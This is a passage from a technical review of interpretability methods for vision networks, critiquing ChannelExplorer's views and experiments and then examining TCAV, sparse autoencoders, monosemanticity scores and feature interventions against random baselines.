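Projecting the lists onto a plane distorts distances, so ChannelExplorer finds clusters in the full lists first, as TopoAct does with activation vectors. It uses X-means, a version of k-means that sets the number of clusters automatically, and draws an outline around each cluster on the plane. In one example, a point lies far from the rest of its class on the plane but within the same cluster outline, so it was close to them in the full data. A bar chart shows how many images of each class a cluster contains.

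The outlines are an improvement over a bare t-SNE plot. However, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also conclude that two groups that overlap in the 2D projection are separable in the full data because k-means assigns them to different clusters. k-means can't show a gap between groups, because it always returns as many clusters as the user requests. If asked to split the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 into two clusters, it returns {1, 2} and {3, 4}, although 2 is as close to 3 as to 1. The bar chart is better evidence, because if clusters computed without labels closely match the classes, the layer does separate them.

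The 2026 version also uses clustering to choose which images to display. It clusters each class's images by their summaries across all layers and picks one image from each cluster. This makes rare kinds of image easier to find but makes them look common. If a class had 970 cats in one cluster and 30 tigers in another, the display would show one of each. The selection can therefore help users notice that a class is mixed, but it doesn't show the proportions.

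### Overlap between two images' strongest channels

The second view is a matrix with a row and a column for every image. For each image, the program selects the fraction $\eta$ of the layer's channels with the highest summaries, and the user can adjust $\eta$. The Jaccard similarity of two images is the intersection over union of their sets of channels. NeuroCartography uses the same ratio to compare two neurons by the images they share.

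If the strongest channels are {1, 2, 3} for one image and {2, 3, 4} for another, the sets share two of their four distinct channels, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Summit also selects strong channels but counts them by class.

The matrix groups images by class and uses darker cells for higher similarity. A dark block between two classes means they share many strong channels, which the paper calls inter-class confusion. A pale block on the diagonal means images of one class have few strong channels in common, which it calls intra-class confusion. These names are a little misleading because neither block means the network makes mistakes. For example, two species of shark can share most of their strong channels while the network reliably tells them apart by the rest.

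Similarity values should also be compared with the similarity expected by chance. If each image's set were a random share $\eta$ of the channels, two images would have a similarity of about $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is 0.05 when the sets contain a tenth of the channels and 0.33 when they contain half. Values computed with different shares therefore aren't comparable. Channels with generally high values, like those that Hohman and colleagues removed from Summit, raise the similarity of every pair. Like Summit's counts, the sets don't reflect how strong a response is, so a blurred photograph that barely activates the layer gets as many "strongest" channels as a sharp one.

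One example in the paper, a pair of images with 193 shared channels out of 1,364, doesn't fit this definition. If every image contributes the same number of channels, the shared and total counts must add up to an even number, as 2 and 4 do in the small example. But 193 and 1,364 add up to 1,557, so the software may select channels somewhat differently from the description.

The program also averages the similarities between classes and builds a hierarchy by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. For 50 ImageNet classes in mixed10, this produced groups of fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects.

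### The same idea in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use similar matrices in representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed in 2008. The method compares systems whose neurons or units can't be paired up, such as a monkey's brain, a human brain and a computer model. Researchers show every system the same pictures and record how differently each system responds to the two pictures in every pair. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The resulting matrices have the same rows and columns, so researchers can correlate them.

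The same approach would work for two layers of a network. Suppose in one layer two dog images have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to a cat image. In another layer, the values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The layers have no channels in common and the numbers differ, but the three pairs are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1.

ChannelExplorer draws a matrix for each layer but leaves the comparison to the viewer. Correlating each matrix with an ideal one, which has 1 for images of the same class and 0 for all other pairs, would give a single number for how well each layer separates the classes. Shuffling the class labels many times would show how high that number gets by chance. Jaccard similarity discards more information than the correlations used in neuroscience, since it ignores every channel below the cutoff and all differences in strength above it.

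### A heat map of channels by images

The third view shows which channels produce the patterns in the other two. Each row is a channel, each column is an image, and a darker cell means a higher summary value. Because the columns are grouped by class, a channel that responds to one class has a dark stripe across that class's columns. In mixed10, the top two rows have such stripes for tiger sharks. Clicking a cell overlays the activation map on the image, so the user can check where the channel responded.

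With thousands of rows, the order matters a great deal. By default, the program sorts the channels by how far the classes differ:

$$\zeta_k=\sum_{u<v} d(s_{ku},\,s_{kv})$$

Here $s_{ku}$ is the list of channel $k$'s summaries for the images in class $u$, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two lists. The sum runs over all pairs of classes, so with five classes it has ten terms.

This formula has two weaknesses, which an invented example with two dogs and two cats makes clear:

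| Channel | Summaries for dogs | Summaries for cats | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.4 |

Channel 2 ranks first although its values are the same for both classes. Taken literally, the formula pairs the first dog with the first cat and the second dog with the second cat, so listing the cats in the opposite order would reduce the distance to zero. Channel 3 separates the classes as cleanly as channel 1 but ranks far below it because its activations are smaller. Dividing the difference between the class averages by the spread within the classes would avoid both problems.

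Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues chose this sort order because it produced the most stripes at the last layer of accurate models, and made the threshold sum the default summary because it produced the most consistent stripes. These choices make sense in a display for finding stripes, but they mean that a striking heat map is partly a result of the settings. A comparison with shuffled class labels would therefore be useful here too.

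### Tigers, oxen and bison

In the first use case, the researchers loaded 50 images labelled "tiger cat". In layers mixed8 to mixed10, the images formed two clusters, one of which contained tigers. ImageNet has a separate class for tigers, so the tiger images were mislabelled.

This is a real labelling error, unlike the ones Krug and colleagues planted in their experiments. The paper doesn't report how many tigers there were or how often a second cluster in other classes turned out to be harmless. A simpler method is to list the images whose predicted class differs from their label, since the network would probably have called many of the mislabelled tigers "tiger". Clusters of activations would be more useful if the network had learned to reproduce the wrong labels, because the activations can still reveal the error, as they did with Krug and colleagues' relabelled zeros.

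The second use case compares four related classes. With ten images per class, the similarity matrix showed that oxen resembled bison and ibexes resembled bighorn sheep. With 20 images per class, the scatterplots separated the oxen into muskoxen and bulls, and the bison into those in cold surroundings and those in hot ones. The two groups of oxen are different animals, but the two groups of bison differ mainly in the background, so a cluster within a class can reflect something unrelated to the object.

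The researchers then sorted all the images of oxen and bison into the new subclasses, corrected the result by hand and retrained the last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. Accuracy stayed the same. This is weaker support than it seems, because oxen and bison make up only 100 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 per class. Even if the new network got all 100 wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. A more relevant test would compare accuracy on the four new subclasses with accuracy after splitting the same classes at random.

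On their software page, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues list eleven more classes with such splits. The splits include black versus white Labradors, open versus closed refrigerators, and spider webs with versus without a spider. The examples are plausible, but without knowing how many classes they examined, we can't tell how often a split has an obvious meaning.

Two further use cases involve networks that produce images. In a network for sharpening photographs, the researchers examined the discriminator, the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones. In its last convolutional block, coral reefs and cliffs strongly activated similar channels, as did orangutans and Persian cats. The researchers suggest that the discriminator relies on textures such as stone and fur. The pairs are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it, for instance by changing the texture and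 keeping the shape.

The other network was Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The activations for 100 descriptions of places separated clearly into natural and urban scenes. The researchers then tried a deliberately vague prompt, "A large open space during day", and the result was close to the natural scenes. They take this as a sign that the model tends to generate natural scenes when the prompt doesn't specify. One image can't establish a tendency, especially since large open spaces are more typical of nature than of cities. Running several vague prompts, each with many random starting points, would be a fairer test.

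### Removing up to 74% of a layer's channels

The researchers found channels at the bottom of the heat map for mixed10 that were active for scattered images of every class. One responded in the lower left corner and another along the border, whatever the photograph showed. The researchers removed more and more channels from the layer and tested the network on all 50,000 validation images.

They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the network's scores rank the images in each class above the others, averaged over the classes. The mAP fell from 0.500 to 0.498 when they removed 74% of the channels, which would leave about 530 of 2,048. The network then ran 12.1% faster on a CPU. On a GPU, the speed didn't change until they had removed about 70% of the channels, and then it improved by about 50%, which is surprising for a change to one block near the end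 of the network.

The 2026 paper by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues says channels were removed in "descending order of importance", which literally means that the most important went first, but their preprint refers to the "bottom 74%" of the channels. The preprint's wording makes more sense because the aim was to remove channels that contribute little. However, the two orders would support opposite conclusions about the ranking, so anyone building on the result should confirm the order in the paper's supplement or code.

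Even if the researchers removed the bottom channels first, the experiment doesn't show that the heat map identified the right ones to remove. To show that, they would need to compare the result with removing a random 74% of the channels from the same layer. Late layers are often highly redundant, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing a few random channels had almost no effect. The sort order also tends to put channels with large activations near the top, so the bottom of the list probably contains many weak channels. Removing weak channels is an established technique that doesn't require a heat map.

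The paper does compare its method with two established ones, one that removes the individual weights closest to zero and one that removes whole filters with small norms. However, the researchers applied these to VGG-16, removing 40% of the weights in the layers, whereas their own method removed up to 74% of the channels in one layer of InceptionV3. The established methods reached an mAP of 0.501. Without the score of the unpruned VGG-16, it isn't clear whether pruning lowered the score, and a similar score on a different network doesn't show which method is better at choosing what to remove.

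The reported variation is also puzzling. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.004 across five runs of each test, but a fixed network normally produces the same answers to the same images each time. Something else must have varied between runs, and the paper doesn't identify it.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments showed that an average over 1,000 classes can also hide large losses in a few of them. The heat map in the paper shows only five classes, and Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that a channel that contributes little to the selected classes might be useful for others. They present control over the losses in each class as an advantage of their method, so results for individual classes would be the natural way to demonstrate it.

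### The study with nine students

Nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course each tried a prototype of ChannelExplorer for an hour. Four worked with deep learning, two studied computer science and three came from other fields. Four sessions took place in person and five online, and one of the paper's authors led every session. The students used InceptionV3 with 25 photographs, five each of great white sharks, tiger sharks, Persian cats, Egyptian cats and African hunting dogs.

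The students first looked at the photographs without the network's predictions and guessed which four might be confusing. Seven chose the same two pairs, one of sharks and one of cats. The other two students pointed to a different pair of cats.

The students then picked a confusing image in the scatterplot and traced it backwards through the layers until the confusion became less noticeable. Seven picked the same white shark, one picked a tiger shark and one a Persian cat. They named layers between mixed6 and mixed10, but nobody named mixed8. The preprint by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues says that the responses "widely varied", while the 2026 paper describes the same range as similar and as evidence of stable reasoning. Their answers covered four of the network's eleven mixed blocks. Since the students worked backwards from the end, they were also more likely to stop at a late layer.

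Everyone agreed that, in the similarity matrix, the hunting dogs had the least confusion and the two kinds of shark were the most similar pair of classes. They disagreed about which class varied most within itself, with five students choosing Persian cats and four choosing white sharks.

Finally, the facilitator explained how to read a channel's contribution from the heat map and asked the students to find channels that responded to the wrong things. All the students chose channels from the bottom half. The researchers removed these channels, and the network performed as well as before. But the program had already sorted the channels that separated the classes least to the bottom, so the students could have succeeded just by following the explanation. As with the pruning experiment, removing the same number of random channels would show whether the students' choices were better than chance.

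The study did not compare ChannelExplorer with any other tool. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues call it controlled and within-subjects, which usually means that each participant tries at least two conditions, but here "controlled" means that everyone used the same network and images. They name the success rate and the time to the first correct hypothesis as outcomes, but they report no figures for either and also say that the tasks have no single correct answer. The study therefore shows that people with some training can read the views and often agree about them. It does not test whether they find real problems more often than they would with a list of misclassified images.

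### Fifty images and the question of cause

The number of images is the main practical limit. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues estimate that the scatterplot can display up to 500 images, but that the similarity matrix and the heat map become hard to read beyond about 50. In the preprint, they put the limit at about 100 images per class. Fifty images produce 1,225 different pairs in the matrix and over 100,000 cells in a heat map of mixed10. A limit of 50 allows ten images from each of five classes, so the user has to know roughly where to look before opening these views. The researchers argue that five images per class are usually enough because the activations they examined rarely formed more than four groups.

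ChannelExplorer's summaries work best for layers whose channels have spatial maps, so the researchers don't recommend the tool for attention layers and transformers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so it is hard to choose groups of images that they could be expected to separate. For models that work in many steps, such as Stable Diffusion, the display shows only one step at a time.

A channel can also separate two classes without affecting which one the network predicts. Suppose that most photographs of bison show snow and most photographs of oxen don't. A channel for snow would produce a clear stripe for bison and rank near the top of the heat map. But if its weights to the two class scores were equal, it would raise both scores by the same amount and not affect which was higher. Conversely, a channel with small differences between classes could decide many close cases if its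 weights were large.

Like Summit's class graphs, the three views don't use the weights that lead from a channel to the class scores. The heat map can sort channels by the size of the weights in their own filters, but those weights determine what a channel responds to, not what happens to its output. A direct test of the snow channel would be to set it to zero and count how many bison the network then labels as oxen. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues mention in their preprint that they were working on a way to switch off channels inside the tool, which would let users run such tests on the stripes they find.

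## Sparse autoencoder features: comparing images by learned directions

ChannelExplorer treats two images as similar if they share many of their strongest channels. This can mislead when a channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a photograph of a cat and one of a car could both activate it strongly.

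One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more kinds of content than it has neurons. Each kind of content would then be a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron would belong to several patterns. If this is right, it makes more sense to compare images by the patterns in their activation vectors than by single neurons, although the patterns are difficult to find.

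### TCAV: a direction from example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that learns one direction at a time. To find a direction for "striped", the user runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activation vectors. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

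The next step estimates whether moving an image's activations along $v$ would raise the score $h_k$ of class $k$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas, where $f(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$ and $X_k$ is the set of images in the class:

$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

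If $S_k$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score for "striped" is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of $S_k$, so a tiny positive effect adds as much as a large one. A statistical test compares the score with the scores of random vectors.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three weaknesses of concept vectors. A vector in one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect in another layer, vectors for different concepts can be entangled, and a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. The last problem arises in convolutional networks because TCAV flattens the activations at all positions in a layer into one long vector. Stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right therefore affect different entries of that vector, like the two dogs in the 2 × 2 example.

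For comparing images, a larger limitation is that TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once, without labels. It is a small network that takes activation vectors from the network under study and learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard version. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat x$:

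$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The SAEs of Stevens and colleagues have 24,576 features for activation vectors of 768 numbers. Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |f_k|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every image, and no feature would need to correspond to anything in particular.

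Other versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations for each vector. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, each time picking the feature that best fits the part of the vector that earlier features left unexplained.

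Suppose a layer has three neurons, and neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars. An SAE has learned four directions: cat (0.6, 0.8, 0), car (0.6, 0, 0.8), grass (0, 1, 0) and road (0, 0, 1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and the SAE keeps only the largest feature activation.

| Photograph | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Encoder totals for cat, car, grass, road | Features kept | Reconstruction |
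|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 4, 0 | 5, 1.8, 4, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Car | 3, 0, 4 | 1.8, 5, 0, 4 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 4 |

The first total is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 for both photographs, but the photographs have no SAE features in common. The SAE has therefore separated the cat from the car, and both reconstructions are exact.

Using the penalty instead of the limit would make the cat feature slightly too weak. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.95, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes.

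### From features back to images

A feature has an activation for every input, so most methods for neurons also work for features. If the SAE takes one vector per patch, each feature has an activation map. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) summarise such a map by its maximum. As with neurons, researchers usually name a feature based on its top-activating images.

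Stevens and colleagues let users start from part of an image instead. The user selects some patches, such as a bird's wing, and the program adds up each feature's activations over those patches. It then shows other images that activate the features with the highest totals and highlights the patches responsible.

A program can compare two whole images by the overlap between their active features, as ChannelExplorer does with strongly activated channels. To compare classes, it can average each feature's activation over each class's images, as ActiVis does with neurons, or count how often the feature is active, as Summit does. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* ranks features by "energy", their average activation over the whole dataset. This ranking finds the features that the SAE uses most, but a feature that is active for every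 image can rank high without helping to tell images apart.

Another approach, sparse probing, tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a class. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects features using 50 training images per class, then measures how well they separate that class from all others. Its six datasets range from ImageNet's 1,000 object classes to 47 textures and 7 facial expressions.

### The monosemanticity score

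Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), wanted to measure whether a unit, meaning a neuron or a feature, responds to one kind of content. Their monosemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly. The program first rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest over all images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, the score is

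$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

where $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate network, usually DINOv2.

For example, suppose two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each 0.1 to a photograph of a car. A neuron with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.5 for the cats and 1 for the car scores (0.45 + 0.1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.3. A feature with the same activations for the cats and 0 for the car scores 0.9.

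Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from several layers of CLIP. They used the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. The highest score of any neuron was 0.01, whereas the best feature of each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In three other vision models, the best SAE features also scored far above the neurons. Scores improved even when an SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, so the extra features aren't the only reason for the improvement.

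The best feature's score is a poor guide to a typical feature's score, however. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the average feature scored between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE, compared with 0.0135 for the average neuron. When the researchers measured similarity with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, neurons averaged about 0.48 and features between 0.52 and 0.63. An MS value is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which network was used to measure similarity.

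The neurons' scores are also suspiciously uniform. In each layer, the best and worst neurons both scored 0.01 when DINOv2 was used to judge similarity. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a unit with the same activation for every image scores the average similarity of all pairs. Something close to this probably happens with CLIP's neurons. If a neuron ranges from −10 to 10 and is near 0 for most images, rescaling gives those images a weight of about 0.5, and thousands of them outweigh the few that activate it strongly. Such a neuron would score about 0.01 even if all its top images showed dogs. Most features don't have this problem because they are exactly zero for most images. The gap between neurons and features therefore partly reflects how often each is active, and a fairer comparison would use only the strongest activations of both.

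Pach and colleagues also checked the score against people's judgements. In 1,000 questions, participants saw only the 16 top images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers to each question matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

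Scoring a feature by how similar its activating images are in a second network may undervalue features for attributes. A feature for "red" could respond consistently to fire engines, tomatoes and roses, but a network that compares whole images would give them low similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no second network. The score is high when the images that activate a feature share many other active features. The "red" feature would probably score low on this measure too.

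### Testing a feature by changing it

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that similar-looking top images don't establish that a feature affects the network's output. To test whether a feature has an effect, Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector, record the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$, change one feature activation, decode the result and add the error back. They then run the rest of the network on the changed vector and compare its output with the original.

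Adding the error back means that whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. For a feature with direction $d_k$ and activation $f_k$, setting the activation to zero simply gives

$$x'=x-f_k\,d_k$$

In the three-neuron example, removing the cat feature turns the cat's vector (3, 4, 0) into (0, 0, 0) and leaves the car's vector unchanged. Setting neuron 1 to zero instead would change both vectors and leave most of the cat's pattern intact.

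In one demonstration, a classifier using CLIP's activations labeled a photograph "blue jay". The images that most activated the strongest feature on the bird's wing showed blue feathers. When Stevens and colleagues reduced that feature, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2 at every patch of a beach scene. A model that assigns a label to each part of the image then marked the sandy area as "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

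Both changes are what we would expect if the features mean what their top images suggest. Random damage would be unlikely to turn a blue jay into that particular bird. But these are selected examples, and the researchers rely mainly on interactive demonstrations. A test of how reliable the effect is would apply the same change to hundreds of blue jays and compare the results with those of equally large changes along other features.

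Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the image-processing part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. For 100 features, they raised the activation to insert a concept into LLaVA's answers, or made it negative to remove the concept. They compared this with difference in means, a simpler method that builds a direction by subtracting one group's average activations from another's. A language model judged the answers.

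| Result | SAE features | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The features were no better at inserting or removing the concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE because the concepts came from its own features, and a concept chosen in advance might have no matching feature. Pach and colleagues also report that a feature for golden retrievers could trigger any answer about dogs, and that some features had no clear effect.

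*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes decoding the changed activations back into a picture so a person can see what the feature adds or removes. This could help when the change has no obvious effect on a class label.

### Features shared by several models

Features from separately trained SAEs have no common numbering, so comparing two networks requires searching for matching features. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. They conclude that CLIP learned such cultural concepts because it was trained with captions.

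That is plausible, but a missing feature is weak evidence that a network lacks the information. DINOv2 could spread it over several features, or another SAE might have found a single feature for it. The two networks also learned from different images, so captions aren't the only difference between them.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the search by training one set of features for several vision networks at once. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share the same list of features. The features computed from one network's activations must also reconstruct the other networks' activations for the same image. Feature 12 then refers to the same thing in every network, so a user can compare its activation maps from different networks on one photograph. The method favours content that all the networks represent, so it is less suited to finding something that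 only CLIP has learned.

Features can also be shared between images and text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) trained SAEs on image patches and words in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both. At layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The paper infers that single-concept features are harder to learn for images. However, the score's baseline depends on how similar the inputs already are, so part of the gap could come from how similarity is measured.

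### Features that change or split

Retraining an SAE from a different random start can produce different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained vision SAEs from three random starts and matched each feature to the most similar direction in another run. In two of the settings, the median cosine similarity of the best matches was about 0.47 and 0.45 (1 means identical directions), and only about 14% and 25% of the features counted as shared. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a related claim, that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

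Differences between SAE training runs matter less for comparing images, because all the images can go through the same SAE. Two SAEs could also divide activations into different features and still identify the same images as similar. One could check this by computing a similarity matrix from each run and correlating the matrices, as neuroscientists do to compare brains. But whether two photographs share "feature 6909" depends on the particular SAE as much as on the network, so it is safer to rely on features that recur in several runs.

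A larger dictionary can also split features. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for spaniels, terriers and hounds. Photographs of a spaniel and a terrier then share the dog feature in the smaller SAE but may share none in the larger one. Both results are valid, but the measured similarity between the images depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

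Matryoshka SAEs are meant to learn both broad and specific features. Their features are arranged in nested groups, and the first group is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. The early groups should learn broad features and the later ones specific features. Pach and colleagues tested this with photographs of plants and animals, using five levels. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured the average depth of the species' common ancestors in the biological classification. From the first level to the last, the depths were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later features were somewhat more specific, but the increase is small, and the first level, which has only three features, scored higher than the second. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares several such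 designs with about 6,000 features each.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from a comparison based on its features. Pach and colleagues measured reconstruction by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In one experiment, allowing fewer active features made the features clearer but the reconstruction less complete. Allowing 50 gave an $R^2$ of 74.9% and an average monosemanticity score of 0.07, while allowing only one gave an $R^2$ of 31.3% and a score of 0.37. They chose 20 as a compromise, which gave an $R^2$ of 66.8%.

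A high $R^2$ can also be misleading, because an SAE can achieve it by reproducing a few huge values while missing much of what distinguishes ordinary patches. In the standard setting of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE left 1.3% of the variation unexplained. But 96% of the variation lay along a single direction, and the longest activation vector was 57 times the median length. Outside that direction, the SAE left 34% of the variation unexplained. The extreme vectors resemble the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found. In a version of the model with trained registers, the overall error and the error outside the dominant direction were nearly the same, at 43% and 44%.

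Stevens and colleagues avoid this problem in interventions by adding the reconstruction error back. This doesn't help when comparing images by their features, because the activations of two images may differ mainly in the part that no feature describes.

The features also depend on the images used to train the SAE. ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog and very few classes for people, so an SAE trained on it is more likely to learn a feature for golden retrievers than one for nurses. If the images being compared come from elsewhere, such as a hospital, one should measure the reconstruction error on them before trusting the features.

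### Are features better than simpler alternatives?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes SAEs as the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons. Whether they work depends partly on the measure used. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on three vision networks and three sets of images, for 27 combinations. They adapted a test used on language models. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid on an image. A language model reads the captions and the feature's activations for five of the images that activate it most, then writes an explanation of the feature. It uses the explanation to predict activations for five other top-activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

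The average scores of the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although $R^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.99. The new score didn't correlate strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or monosemanticity. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that features are interpretable.

The conclusion seems right, but two choices make the features look worse than they might be. First, the standard SAEs kept about half of their 12,288 features active and the TopK SAEs a fifth, or roughly 2,450, which is hardly sparse for describing vectors of at most 768 numbers. The matching pursuit SAEs used only 100 features and did best, with a mean score of 0.35 over the nine combinations of network and images, compared with 0.26 for the standard SAEs and 0.08 for TopK. Second, Chiaburu and colleagues divided the monosemanticity score by the number of image pairs instead of the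 total weight, which gives any rarely active feature a score near zero. Their values therefore can't be compared with those of Pach and colleagues. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead checks features against concepts that people have labelled.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether training matters by comparing trained SAEs for CLIP with SAEs whose weights were random. It displayed images from several levels of each feature's activation range, not only the top. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference was "not always sharp".

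The same paper also reports results for a language model, Gemma-2-2B. An SAE whose feature directions stayed random throughout training explained 43% of the variation, against 85% for a fully trained SAE. Yet when a single feature had to recognise a category, the SAE with random directions scored 0.669, against 0.721 for the trained one. When the researchers edited features to change the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.562 and 0.720, respectively. On satellite data, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with untrained directions had lower average monosemanticity scores than trained ones but reached much of the same level.

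Random directions are therefore a demanding baseline, and a good score means little without that comparison. A task with a known answer, such as finding the tigers among ImageNet's "tiger cats", could test whether features help with comparing images. One could run the same clustering procedure on the network's neurons, its principal components, an SAE with random directions and a trained SAE. If the trained SAE's features didn't find more of the tigers than the other three, the SAE would not be worth its reconstruction error.
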